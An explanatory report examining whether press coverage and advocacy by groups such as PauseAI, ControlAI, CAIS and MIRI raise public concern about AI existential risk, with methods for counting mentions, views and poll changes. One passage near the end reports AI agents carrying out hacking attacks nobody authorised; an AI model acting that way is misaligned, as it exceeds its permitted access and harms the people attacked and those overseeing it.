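# Do media coverage and advocacy campaigns raise mass public concern about AI risk?

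## The claim and the steps it depends on

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence, ranging from job losses and fraud to a loss of human control over AI systems. The most extreme form is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For years, mostly specialists discussed existential risk. Since 2023 a small number of non-profit groups have brought it to newspapers, video channels and parliaments, partly because they believe governments will restrain AI companies if enough ordinary people want them to. The groups often report success in press mentions, video views, signatures and messages sent to lawmakers. These figures are evidence of activity. For that activity to make many people worry more about AI, rank it higher among political issues or do anything about it, further steps must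 succeed, and any of them can fail.

### Who campaigns, and for what

Fortune (2023) described the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, as among the most vocal organisations calling for AI regulation. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, does research, training and advocacy. CAIS reported in its newsletter, *AISN #45* (2024), that it had launched a political arm, which co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. In *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, it also promised to get households across the country talking about AI risk.

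PauseAI is a federation of national protest groups, with an independent American counterpart. It wants a global pause on AI development and an international agency to decide when companies may safely build more powerful systems, according to PauseAI UK's 2026 account of its strategy. ControlAI wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, which is AI more capable than humans in all domains. Its staff brief lawmakers in several countries, and its online tools help members of the public write to their representatives, according to ControlAI's (2026) account of its results.

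The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved from technical research towards policy and communications in 2023. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) states its objective as a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems. The Seismic Foundation studies which messages about AI move the public. Two of its staff helped write *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which advises campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction.

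MIRI does not invest in protests, which it considers outside its strengths, while PauseAI UK leaves mass persuasion largely to others and concentrates on organising people who are already worried. A bigger protest could therefore be a success for PauseAI UK even if nobody outside the protest changed their mind.

### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, and newspapers were reporting it a week later. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. A single paragraph of questions covered propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023)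 soon explained that the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research or on products already in use.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no policy demand. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted the signatories, who included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) presented the statement as a follow-up to the pause letter, with experts coming together "again" to express worry.

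The pause letter formally addressed laboratories and governments, so public opinion was at most an indirect target. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was more open about wanting an audience. The introduction to its *Statement on AI Risk* says the statement aims to "open up discussion" and to create common knowledge of how many experts took the severe risks seriously. The launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), added the hope of bringing existential risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas considered acceptable in mainstream politics. *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* (Vincent, 2023) reports that CAIS director Dan Hendrycks told an Australian broadcaster that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

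In a comment on the essay *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, another group that informs the public, called the two statements "media moments" that almost all media had reported, and wanted more of them. In a new statement that year, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

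### The claim in five premises

The claim that such campaigns raise mass concern, and that the concern then matters politically, rests on five premises:

1. A campaign produces press coverage, or views of its own material.
2. People are exposed to it, in the sense that they actually see, hear or read the message.
3. Exposure raises their concern about AI.
4. Their concern becomes salient, so that AI moves up the list of issues they care about.
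5. Salience becomes mobilisation: people vote, protest, donate or write to a representative because of AI.

A newspaper can publish an article that few subscribers open, and a platform can count an ad as viewed when the person was looking elsewhere, so a campaign can get coverage or views without people seeing its message. People who read a warning closely may still come away no more worried, because they don't believe it or were already worried. Trippenbach and colleagues expect this with extinction warnings in particular, because reminders of death tend to make people defensive, so they notice a bold message and then dismiss it. This is an inference from general research on reminders of death, and experiments can test whether it applies to AI.

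People can then be concerned about AI risk without making it a priority. Around 60% of the public say in various polls that they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet Trippenbach and colleagues found in five countries that people rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Even strong concern about an issue may not lead people to act politically. In the same paper's focus groups, participants cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected the threat from AI with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

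A campaign can reach many people and mobilise very few, because only a fraction of them pass each step. In a hypothetical campaign, 10 million people are shown a video. If 30% take it in, 5% of those become more worried, 10% of the newly worried come to treat AI as a priority, and 10% of that group act, the campaign has mobilised 1,500 people. Raising the share who become more worried from 5% to 50% would have the same effect as finding 90 million more viewers. The extra viewers would help only if they resembled the first 10 million, since people who already agreed would only increase the view count.

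Campaigners think in similar steps. MIRI describes a cycle in which someone new to the subject hears about it on a talk show, looks up a website or book, becomes more informed and concerned, and then subscribes to regular reminders. MIRI drew the cycle to find where people drop out. It also conceded that it is hard to measure how well its op-eds, podcasts and interviews work, so it tried all of them.

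The sequence is a simplification. Action can lead to coverage as well as follow from it. For example, PauseAI UK counted about 300 people at a march in London in February 2026, and *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Independent* reported on it. An article may also influence a minister without any voter noticing it. But a claim about *mass* concern depends on the first three premises, and a claim about mass political pressure depends on all five.

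### Concern, salience and mobilisation

A nurse called Dana might tell a pollster that she is very worried about people losing control of AI. This is concern, which is how worried people say they are about a risk or how likely they think it is. (Polls that ask about worry need not agree with polls that ask about likelihood.) The following week, another pollster asks her to name the most important problem facing the country, and she names the cost of housing. AI has little salience for her, meaning importance compared with other issues. She also shows no mobilisation, since she votes on housing and health care at the next election and has never gone to a protest about AI or written to anyone about it.

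A campaign could make Dana more worried about AI without changing anything a politician would notice. It could also get her to act without making AI a priority for her. For example, the website 5 Calls, which gives Americans scripts for phoning Congress, has a script called *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, to which ControlAI contributed content. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their models. If a friend sent Dana the link and she made the call, that would be mobilisation, but it would be weak evidence of how much AI matters to her compared with her rent.

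Thane Ruthenis, who wrote the essay on advocacy mentioned above, thinks the order of the steps matters a lot. In his model of protest, the first people to turn up are those willing to show their beliefs alone. Their presence draws in people who need that much company, and each larger protest draws in people who need more. This cascade can only start if enough people already hold the belief. He therefore considered PauseAI's protests premature, and feared that many people would first encounter AI risk through what looked like a fringe group. Other commenters replied that large protests generally grow out of small ones, and neither side offered much evidence about AI protests.

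Mobilisation may also take forms that campaigners reject. After some opponents of AI celebrated a violent attack, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn anxiety into politics.

### Telling a campaign's effect from everything else

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from their opinions on those issues. A month of front-page stories about AI might make the issue more important to Dana without changing her opinion of it. Framing is the presentation of an issue so that some aspects stand out, for example AI as a threat to jobs or to survival. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Ruthenis writes that persuasion gives people new beliefs or changes old ones,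 whereas framing changes how much weight they put on beliefs they already have.

The counterfactual effect of a campaign is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, which is the main difficulty in judging the events of 2023. FLI published its letter in the same month that GPT-4 was released and four months after ChatGPT's release, so if the public grew more worried that spring, the technology is as plausible a cause as the letter. CAIS's press release for its statement cited a recent poll, taken before the statement came out, in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future.

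PauseAI UK's model of public opinion would make the same difficulty permanent. In the model, people fall along a bell curve according to how much evidence they need before superhuman AI worries them. As AI improves, more people reach their threshold, and PauseAI UK expects this to drive its growth more than anyone's outreach. If the model is right, concern would rise even without campaigns. *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay by an outreach advocate, credits advocacy, media attention and prominent voices with putting AI risk on the policy agenda. But it argues from the order of events, which would look much the same under PauseAI UK's model.

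The standard way to measure a message's effect is to choose at random who sees it. With enough people, those who see it and those who don't differ only by chance in everything else, so a difference in their later answers estimates the effect. Comparing people who follow AI news with people who don't would mislead, since people who are already worried may seek the news out. In a survey experiment, the researchers supply the exposure, so the result is evidence about whether a message raises concern among people who see it, not about how many would have come across it at home.

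A poll's margin of error describes how far its result may differ from the true figure because it questioned only a sample of people. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ give some answer, the usual 95% margin is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 people and an answer near 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way. For the *change* between two such polls it is about 4.4 points, so a rise in concern from 50% to 53% could easily be noise. The same applies to experiments. If 45% of 500 people who saw a warning are worried, against 38% of 500 who did not, the effect is 7 points with a margin of about 6. The margin doesn't include errors from sources other than sampling, such as a leading question or a panel of volunteers who match the public's demographics but differ from it in other ways.

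### Why campaigners want mass concern, and a rival view

The political argument for reaching the public, as MIRI puts it, is that elected policymakers want to please their constituents, so the more the public calls for regulation, the more likely regulation becomes. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) expected that public opinion would have to shift further before governments changed course. PauseAI UK adds that overcoming industry lobbying requires deep support across the public. It admits that concern does not turn into coordinated action by itself, which is why it organises.

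Trippenbach and colleagues base their argument on salience, or how much the public cares about an issue. They cite research by the political scientist Jason Barabas for the view that elites and institutions decide the outcome when salience is low. They argue that in the United States this means policy friendly to the technology industry unless large numbers of people mobilise.

The head of the French think tank CeSIA starts from a similar picture but puts more emphasis on talking to policymakers directly. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he separates a "public incentive funnel", which makes inaction politically damaging, from a "belief funnel", in which individual policymakers first learn that serious people see a problem, then become convinced of it, and then push for safety even when that harms their own interests. He thinks both matter. By his own rough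 estimate, though, most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He wants advocates to have those conversations repeatedly, both with policymakers and with the officials, advisers and journalists around each leader. He points out that his organisation does this kind of work.

ControlAI tries both routes. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes the organization's Direct Institutional Plan, which is to design policies and inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, starting with lawmakers and civil servants. Its public campaign sends those lawmakers messages from constituents.

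The finding about elites and obscure issues does not settle whether campaigners should focus on the public or on insiders. If insiders decide the issues that voters ignore, one campaigner may conclude that voters must be alerted, and another that insiders are the people to talk to while the issue is still obscure. Much depends on whether a privately convinced lawmaker will act without demand from voters. It also matters what voters would ask for. MIRI fears that ordinary political bargaining will reduce its demands to ineffective compromises, and wants policymakers to understand the danger for themselves. The head of CeSIA observes that at the most recent G7 meeting, governments put child safety first among AI risks, and the ministers' declaration did not include loss of control.

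## Press mentions: what a count of news coverage measures

Campaigns usually report coverage, the first step in the claim, as a number of press mentions. A press mention is one published news item that names a campaign, its spokesperson or its issue. The total depends heavily on which outlets and search terms people choose and how they count copies of the same article. Two careful people can reach totals that differ a hundredfold for the same week of news.

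### How to count

A web search returns a lot of material that isn't journalism. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared coverage of AI risks in six countries from January 2022 to October 2024. Their first search returned 921,057 links. To exclude aggregators and sites that distribute press releases, they kept only links from a curated list of news outlets, which removed about four in five and left 178,172. A campaign that reports the raw total from a monitoring tool could be counting its own press release several times.

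The count depends just as much on the search terms. To find articles about AI in general, the researchers compiled 40 terms from the most frequent AI-related phrases in *New York Times* articles on the subject and phrases from 2,724 reports of AI incidents. Searches for a single campaign can also miss relevant articles or include irrelevant ones. PauseAI writes its name as one word, but Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026), a report on a march that November, calls the organisers "Pause AI UK". A search for the one-word spelling would miss that article, while a search for "pause AI" would find it along with any article that uses those two words about the 2023 open letter.

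A count of press mentions also depends on how it treats reprints, because news agencies sell the same report to many outlets. If an agency writes one report about a protest and 120 news sites reprint it, a count of web pages gives 120 mentions and a count of distinct reports gives one. The page count helps estimate how many readers could have come across the protest, although some of the sites may have hardly any readers. The report count is a better guide to how many newsrooms thought the protest was worth a journalist's time.

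Software can merge copies by comparing short runs of words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of five-word sequences in two articles, their overlap is $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$, and an analyst might treat any pair above 0.8 as one report. This catches straight reprints but not translations. At the November march, the Turkish agency Anadolu interviewed a protester called Chris. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, in English, and Sada El-Balad's *البشرية ستنقرض.. مظاهرات في لندن تطالب بوقف تطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in Arabic, both include his warnings and those of the same two other marchers, but word matching would count the articles as two reports.

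A total also needs something to compare it with. Suppose news sites published 6,000 pages about AI in the invented week, or 2,400 distinct articles after merging copies. The protest then makes up 2% of AI coverage by pages and 0.04% by distinct articles. A campaign's share of AI coverage shows whether it is getting a larger part of the discussion of AI. If a new model doubles the amount of AI news and the campaign's mentions also double, that share stays the same. AI's share of all news shows whether AI is getting more attention relative to subjects such as wars, elections and sport, which is what matters for agenda-setting.

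A front-page headline and a passing reference in the twentieth paragraph each count as one mention, so someone has to read the articles. Coders usually record prominence and tone, and it helps to code tone towards the campaign separately from tone towards its claim. For example, the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) discusses the idea of extinction at length in order to reject it, and tells readers to worry about the people who run AI systems. A count of articles on extinction would include this column alongside the warnings it disputes.

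To check that the coding rules are clear, two people code the same sample independently. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) report an alpha of 0.97 for two researchers who sorted 1,060 descriptions of AI harms into categories. A language model then sorted the rest.

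### What the databases miss

Both of these studies used GDELT, a free database that tracks online news in many languages and returns links and basic details for any search term. GDELT covers so many sites that the researchers needed a list of genuine news outlets to filter its results. They took the list from Media Cloud, a research project that organises online news into collections of outlets. The collection they used has 1,064 outlets publishing in English across 177 countries. It leaves out news in languages such as Hindi and Zulu, so a count based on it would miss any coverage of a campaign that wasn't in English.

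Researchers who collect links to news coverage can't always read the articles. When Allaham and colleagues tried to download the 178,172 articles in the six-country study, they got 31,252, or 17.5%. The rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. Newspapers with paywalls are often the ones campaigners most want to appear in. Researchers using this method could easily find the link to *The Wall Street Journal*'s report on the London march of February 2026 but be unable to read the text.

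LexisNexis and Factiva are commercial archives that license the full text of newspapers, magazines and agency reports, so subscribers can search many articles that free tools can't open. But the archives include a publication only if its publisher has agreed to license it. If a large newspaper joins an archive halfway through a study, the number of articles about AI will rise even if no publication has printed more of them. An analyst can avoid this by counting only articles from a fixed list of publications that the archive covers for the whole period.

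Searches of written articles also miss broadcasts. In September 2026, much of the discussion of extinction took place in television interviews, and a count of web pages would not reflect how many people watched them.

### Three different totals

A campaign that says it got 500 press mentions might mean any of these:

- items that name the organisation;
- items about its issue, whether or not they name the organisation;
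- items that would not have appeared without the organisation.

These totals overlap less than one might expect. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) briefly summarises a statement by the groups behind the February march, so their work caused this item.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of a Fox News column, traces a wave of frightening stories to this post by "a guy nobody has heard of". A campaign group that counted every article about extinction that month would have recorded its highest monthly total ever because of someone else's resignation and post. If a reporter had phoned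 the group for a quotation, the article would also have counted as a mention of the group, even though it would have been published without the quotation.

The campaign caused only the items that would not have appeared without it, and these are the hardest to count. Researchers can look for them by asking journalists where they got the story, or by finding articles that came out just after a press release and follow its wording. Comparing the total with that of the weeks before a campaign event is less reliable, because the amount of other AI news changes from week to week. A newspaper may also cover a protest in place of another article on AI risk, in which case the campaign does not increase the total.

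Counting the articles that name a group can also understate its effect on coverage. If a group introduces a reporter to a scientist who is worried about AI, and the reporter writes about the scientist without mentioning the group, the count leaves out an article the group caused.

### The London march of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a new group focused on the existing harms of AI, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Estimates of the turnout differ. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 marchers in a press release. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported an estimated 300 at the peak and Pull the Plug's count of 500 over the whole day, including people at the discussion afterwards. A volunteer writing for Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands". Evans (2026) counted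 100 activists at the opening rally of what appears to be the same event in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, written for *The Spectator*.

The organisers' figure was repeated most widely. Nine months later, Anews and Yeni Şafak both described the February march in a sentence that matches PauseAI's press release almost word for word, including "more than 300". Neither outlet attributed the sentence, so readers could not tell that the figure came from the organisers, though it is close to Transformer's estimate. The outlets may have taken the sentence from an earlier agency report.

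A march of a few hundred people got the attention of *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Independent* and *MIT Technology Review*. The crowd was tiny by London standards, as Transformer pointed out, although a PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people. The march was newsworthy at almost any size because organisers could describe it as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. It also went past famous companies and took place in a week when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was dominating the headlines, so editors were already interested in AI. It is therefore hard to say how much coverage the march would have got in a quieter week.

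The coverage is weak evidence about public opinion. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said in the press release that each of the group's protests was bigger than the last and that AI safety was "rapidly becoming a priority for the public". Growing protests show that the organisers are finding more people willing to march. But the 300 people who came chose to be there, so their turnout doesn't show what other residents think in a city of around nine million.

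Some marchers were protesting about issues other than extinction. Transformer's reporter often heard about data centres and their use of water. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators complained that AI companies were copying artists' work, though a computing graduate mentioned being turned into paperclips, a well-known thought experiment about a misdirected superintelligence. In *thoughts on the pause ai protest*, a marcher complained that the event felt like a general left-wing protest against big technology companies, with speeches about monopolies and nuclear-powered data centres. Counting every report on the march as coverage of existential risk would therefore overstate how much newspapers covered that risk.

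The coverage also varied in tone. Evans's column, which has "misery" in its title, makes fun of the rally, but it still counts as a mention in a magazine with a national readership. Field studies of other protests address the separate question of whether protests change the views of people who see or read about them.

### Why advertising prices are a poor measure

Media-monitoring companies sometimes express coverage as a sum of money called an advertising value equivalent (AVE), which is what the same space or airtime would have cost as an advertisement. If a newspaper charges £20,000 for a half-page advertisement (an invented price), a half-page article about a march has an AVE of £20,000. A client can compare the total AVE of its coverage with the campaign's budget.

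Public relations bodies have rejected this measure since 2010. That June, 200 delegates from 33 countries adopted the first Barcelona Principles, a set of guidelines for evaluating communication, according to Adweek's *Weber Shandwick Says Ad Value Equivalency Not Part of PR Measurement*. AMEC, the industry's international measurement association, updates the principles every five years, most recently in June 2025. Under the current fifth principle, AVEs are invalid and practitioners should measure what communication contributes through "its outcome and impact" (AMEC, *Introducing the refreshed Barcelona Principles 4.0*, 2025).

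PR Academy's *Launch of Barcelona Principles 4.0 for measurement and evaluation* describes an advertising value equivalent (AVE) as a comparison of advertising apples with earned-media oranges. Advertisers pay partly to choose the words and the picture, but a campaign can't choose them in a news article. Evans's column would be valued at the full advertising price even though it mocks the people in it. The price of the space also doesn't show whether anyone read the article or believed it. PR Academy separates outputs, such as articles, from audience engagement and changes in behaviour, and an AVE puts a price only on outputs.

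Advertising value equivalency (AVE) survives because it is convenient. Wadds' *Leadership means confronting the systemic measurement crisis in public relations* found it still built into the leading monitoring platforms, including Cision and Meltwater, in 2025. Campaigners who subscribe to one of these platforms may therefore see an AVE in their reports without having asked for one. Some clients do ask for it. A practitioner writing in New Digital Age described requests from two unrelated clients within months of each other, and complained that the measure "flatters volume over value". In the invented agency example, the 120 reprints would multiply the AVE.

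### Which harms the news covers

A count of articles about AI gives little information about which dangers readers hear of. The two studies by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos break coverage down by type of harm. Both cover January 2022 to October 2024, and both used the language model GPT-4o to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into categories.

The larger study covered 27 countries. Allaham and colleagues downloaded 42,853 articles, of which 16,312 reported at least one harm. An article could appear in more than one category. Of the articles reporting harm, 50.6% reported what the researchers called societal risks, mostly economic harm, deception and political manipulation. Another 32.9% dealt with legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk, which in this study includes loss of control and AI acting against human interests, appeared in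 7.24%, and environmental harm in 1.86%.

The percentage also depends on the denominator. The 7.24% is a share of the articles about AI harms. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, which is under 3% of all the AI articles the researchers collected.

Existential risk got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% of articles about harms, and the least in Africa. In North America, the share was 6.7%. Right-leaning outlets covered it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%). In Oceania, 23.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets mentioned it, but the sample included very few such outlets.

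These smaller differences deserve caution because the model made many mistakes. Precision is the share of items a model puts in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of items belonging there that the model finds. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, with 1 the best possible score. GPT-4o's F1 averaged only 0.60 across the categories. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which its recall was at least 70%, though its precision in a few of these was in the low to mid 60s. At 65% precision and 70% recall, a model that flags 1,000 summaries is right about 650 of them, out of about 929 that belong in the category. The total is close to the true count, but 350 of the flagged summaries are wrong. The study gives good grounds for thinking that existential risk was a small part of the news, but much weaker grounds for ranking regions that are two points apart.

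In the six-country study, GPT-4o was more accurate at sorting harms into the seven categories of a risk list compiled at MIT, with an F1 of 0.90. Allaham and colleagues found clear differences between countries. The table shows the share of each country's articles that reported three of the most common kinds of harm.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
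|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Economic harm was the leading concern in South Africa, for instance, while British and Australian outlets reported malicious use slightly more often.

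The researchers also compared American outlets by political leaning. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% from left-leaning ones, but the two sides feared different kinds of misuse. Right-leaning outlets often feared that governments or companies would make AI "woke" and suppress conservative views, while left-leaning outlets feared that AI would spread far-right content. Economic and environmental harm appeared in 36.7% of articles from left-leaning outlets and 25.7% from right-leaning ones.

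This study has no separate category for extinction, which it counts under safety failures and limitations. That category appeared in 20.0% of American articles. Within it, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote about human extinction, so the 20% includes more than coverage of existential risk.

Both datasets end almost two years before the wave of September 2026, and accounts of its size are mostly impressions. The Los Angeles Times columnist thought that nearly every news site and cable show had covered the subject, and Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that the coverage offered few answers. They are probably right that there was a lot of coverage, but impressions can't show whether existential risk rose from 7% of articles about AI harms to 15% or to 50%, or how quickly the wave passed.

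### Do reporters overlook who is behind the warnings?

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that journalists quote warnings of extinction without explaining the networks they come from. The writer names two overlapping movements. The rationality movement developed around online forums such as LessWrong and includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI. Effective altruism tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and many of its donors support work on AI risk. She credits three wealthy funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, with the spread of hundreds of organisations working on existential risk. She also notes that the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. She says reporters should ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it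 and who pays for their work.

If ten organisations that warn of extinction share a donor and learnt their arguments from the same few writers, their warnings are closer to two or three separate judgements than ten. A reader who doesn't know this will overestimate how much independent people agree, and may give the warnings too much weight.

The essay's evidence that reporters leave this out is weaker. Its author looked for in-depth coverage of the movements and found little, but she doesn't count the articles that omit them, and she concedes that some leading AI journalists cover them. A content analysis could settle the question by sampling articles that quote extinction warnings and counting how many mention the speaker's funding or affiliations.

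Later coverage gives her critics some support. Al Bayan's *أيديولوجيا الخوف.. الجانب المظلم لذعر الذكاء الاصطناعي* summarises an opinion piece in *The Washington Post* that names effective altruism as a main driver of fear about AI. Kommersant's press review from September 2026, *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»*, cites a writer in *The Times* of London who points to the self-interest of technology billionaires who predict disaster. The Fox News column carried by Formosa Deportiva repeats the suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that would protect their lead. But these are mostly opinion pieces, and the complaint was about news reports. Two of them also question the motives of companies, not the funding of non-profit groups.

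The Freethink essay also says that doomsday scenarios "flooded" the media in 2023. That could be true even though existential risk appeared in 7% of articles about harms, because the 7% is an average over 34 months and coverage could have been much heavier for a few weeks. Articles also differ widely in readership, which a count that gives every article equal weight would not reflect. The essay cites a *Guardian* writer's remark that his piece on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on best cases.

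A better reply to the criticism is that knowing who funds a warning doesn't show whether it is true. Reporters should disclose the funding of campaign groups, as they should disclose the financial interests of people who say AI is safe. Readers would still need to judge the arguments, and some of the evidence comes from outside the movements. A commentator in *Der Spiegel*, also quoted by Kommersant, wrote that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed the warnings as publicity through fear. He changed his mind after AI agents carried out several hacking attacks that nobody had authorised and he read independent experts' reports on them.

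## Campaign reach: views, minutes, signatures and messages

Press coverage depends on editors, but campaigns also address the public directly through videos, advertisements and online tools for signing a statement or writing to a politician. Platforms count these automatically, so the totals look more exact than a tally of press mentions. But most count what appeared on screens, and only a few count what people watched or did.

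### Impressions, people and views

An impression is one display of an advertisement, post or video to a person, whether or not the person noticed it. Reach is the number of different people who had at least one such display, and frequency is the number of displays each of them had on average. The three are linked by a simple formula:

reach = impressions / average frequency

The number of impressions alone doesn't show how many people a campaign reached. Twelve million impressions could mean that 3 million people saw an advertisement an average of 4 times each, or that 1 million people saw it an average of 12 times each.

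Adding up the audiences of several channels causes a similar problem, because it can count the same person more than once. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, suggests that people who watch YouTube videos about AI risk tend to subscribe to all the channels that make them. Trazzi runs such a channel and formed this impression by talking to viewers. Five channels with 200,000 subscribers each could have anywhere from slightly over 200,000 to a million different subscribers in total.

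Platforms count views differently, so a million TikTok views are not equivalent to a million views of a half-hour YouTube video. TikTok counts a view as soon as a video starts, and Instagram counts both starts and replays. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time a Short (a brief vertical video) starts or repeats. For longer videos, YouTube publishes no exact threshold, though creators usually assume about 30 seconds. YouTube counts a view of a skippable advertisement if someone watches 30 seconds of it, watches all of it when it is shorter than that, or clicks on it.

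Trazzi's most successful TikTok clip had 1.4 million views, but more than a million of those viewers left before the end. According to TikTok's statistics, 15.5% of viewers (about 217,000 people) watched all of it, and about 11,000 started following his account.

Watch time, the total number of minutes a video was played, better distinguishes a clip that people skip from one they finish, although it also includes minutes when nobody is watching.

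Signing a petition and writing to a lawmaker are actions, so totals of signatures and messages are better evidence of mobilisation than of exposure. A signature total is close to the number of people who signed if the organiser removes duplicates. A message total can be well above the number of people who wrote, because one person can write to several lawmakers or write more than once.

### Paid and organic views

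A view is organic if the viewer looked for the video or the platform recommended it without payment, and paid if an advertiser bought the display. Most public view counts combine the two. Trazzi suggests comparing likes with views to detect paid promotion. A podcast episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which he considers 20 to 40 times too low for a video that nobody promoted. A low ratio is a reason to ask the creator about paid views, but it doesn't prove there were any, because it could also mean that people disliked the episode.

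ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Many viewers of the sponsored videos were presumably there because they already liked the creator, so the view counts mostly reflect the creators' popularity and aren't a sign of public interest in ControlAI. Sponsorship is still a real advantage for a campaign trying to raise mass concern, since a science audience probably includes many people who would never search for a video about superintelligence.

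These totals are small compared with everything else people watch about AI. *Memes > Doom*, an analysis in the newsletter Free Systems, collected about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026 that matched AI-related keywords. Together they had more than 2 billion views. Language models sorted the videos into those that embrace AI and those that resist it. The first group, mostly memes, productivity tips and creative tools, outnumbered the second by 3 to 1.

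Existential risk made up 8% of views of the resisting content, compared with 22% for creative theft, 19% for deepfakes and misinformation, and 13% for job displacement. If the 3 to 1 ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounted for about 40 million of the 2 billion views, or 2%. That share includes videos that no campaign paid for, and many of the most popular ones showed well-known figures such as Geoffrey Hinton giving their opinions. The sample depends on the chosen keywords, and the classification covers what creators said, not what viewers thought of it.

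### Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (September 2025) tried to compare channels by what a donor gets for a dollar. Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, and introduced the work by noting that AI safety videos were among the platform's most popular projects. The two were therefore rating a type of work that Manifund pays for, and they hoped to use the results to decide what to fund.

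Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

$$\text{QAVM} = V \times L \times w \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

Here $V$ is the number of views, $L$ the length of the video in minutes and $w$ the average share that people watch. The last three terms adjust for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and its alignment with what the donor wants to say. The score per dollar is the result divided by the cost, which includes unpaid time and is net of revenue. Where creators didn't supply data, Abramovitch assumed that people watch 33% of a video.

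A reader's comment on the post applied the first part of the formula to *Writing Doom*, a short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. The film had 507,000 views and lasts 27 minutes. If people watched a third of it on average, they watched

$$507{,}000 \times 27 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 4{,}563{,}000$$

minutes. The film had won a $20,000 prize, and if it cost that much to make, each dollar bought 228 minutes before any adjustment for quality. The commenter didn't know the real cost. Trazzi thought it was under $20,000 and possibly under $10,000, which would double the score to 456. On the other hand, Trazzi's own most-viewed podcasts hold people for only 12% of their length, and at that share the film would score 82.

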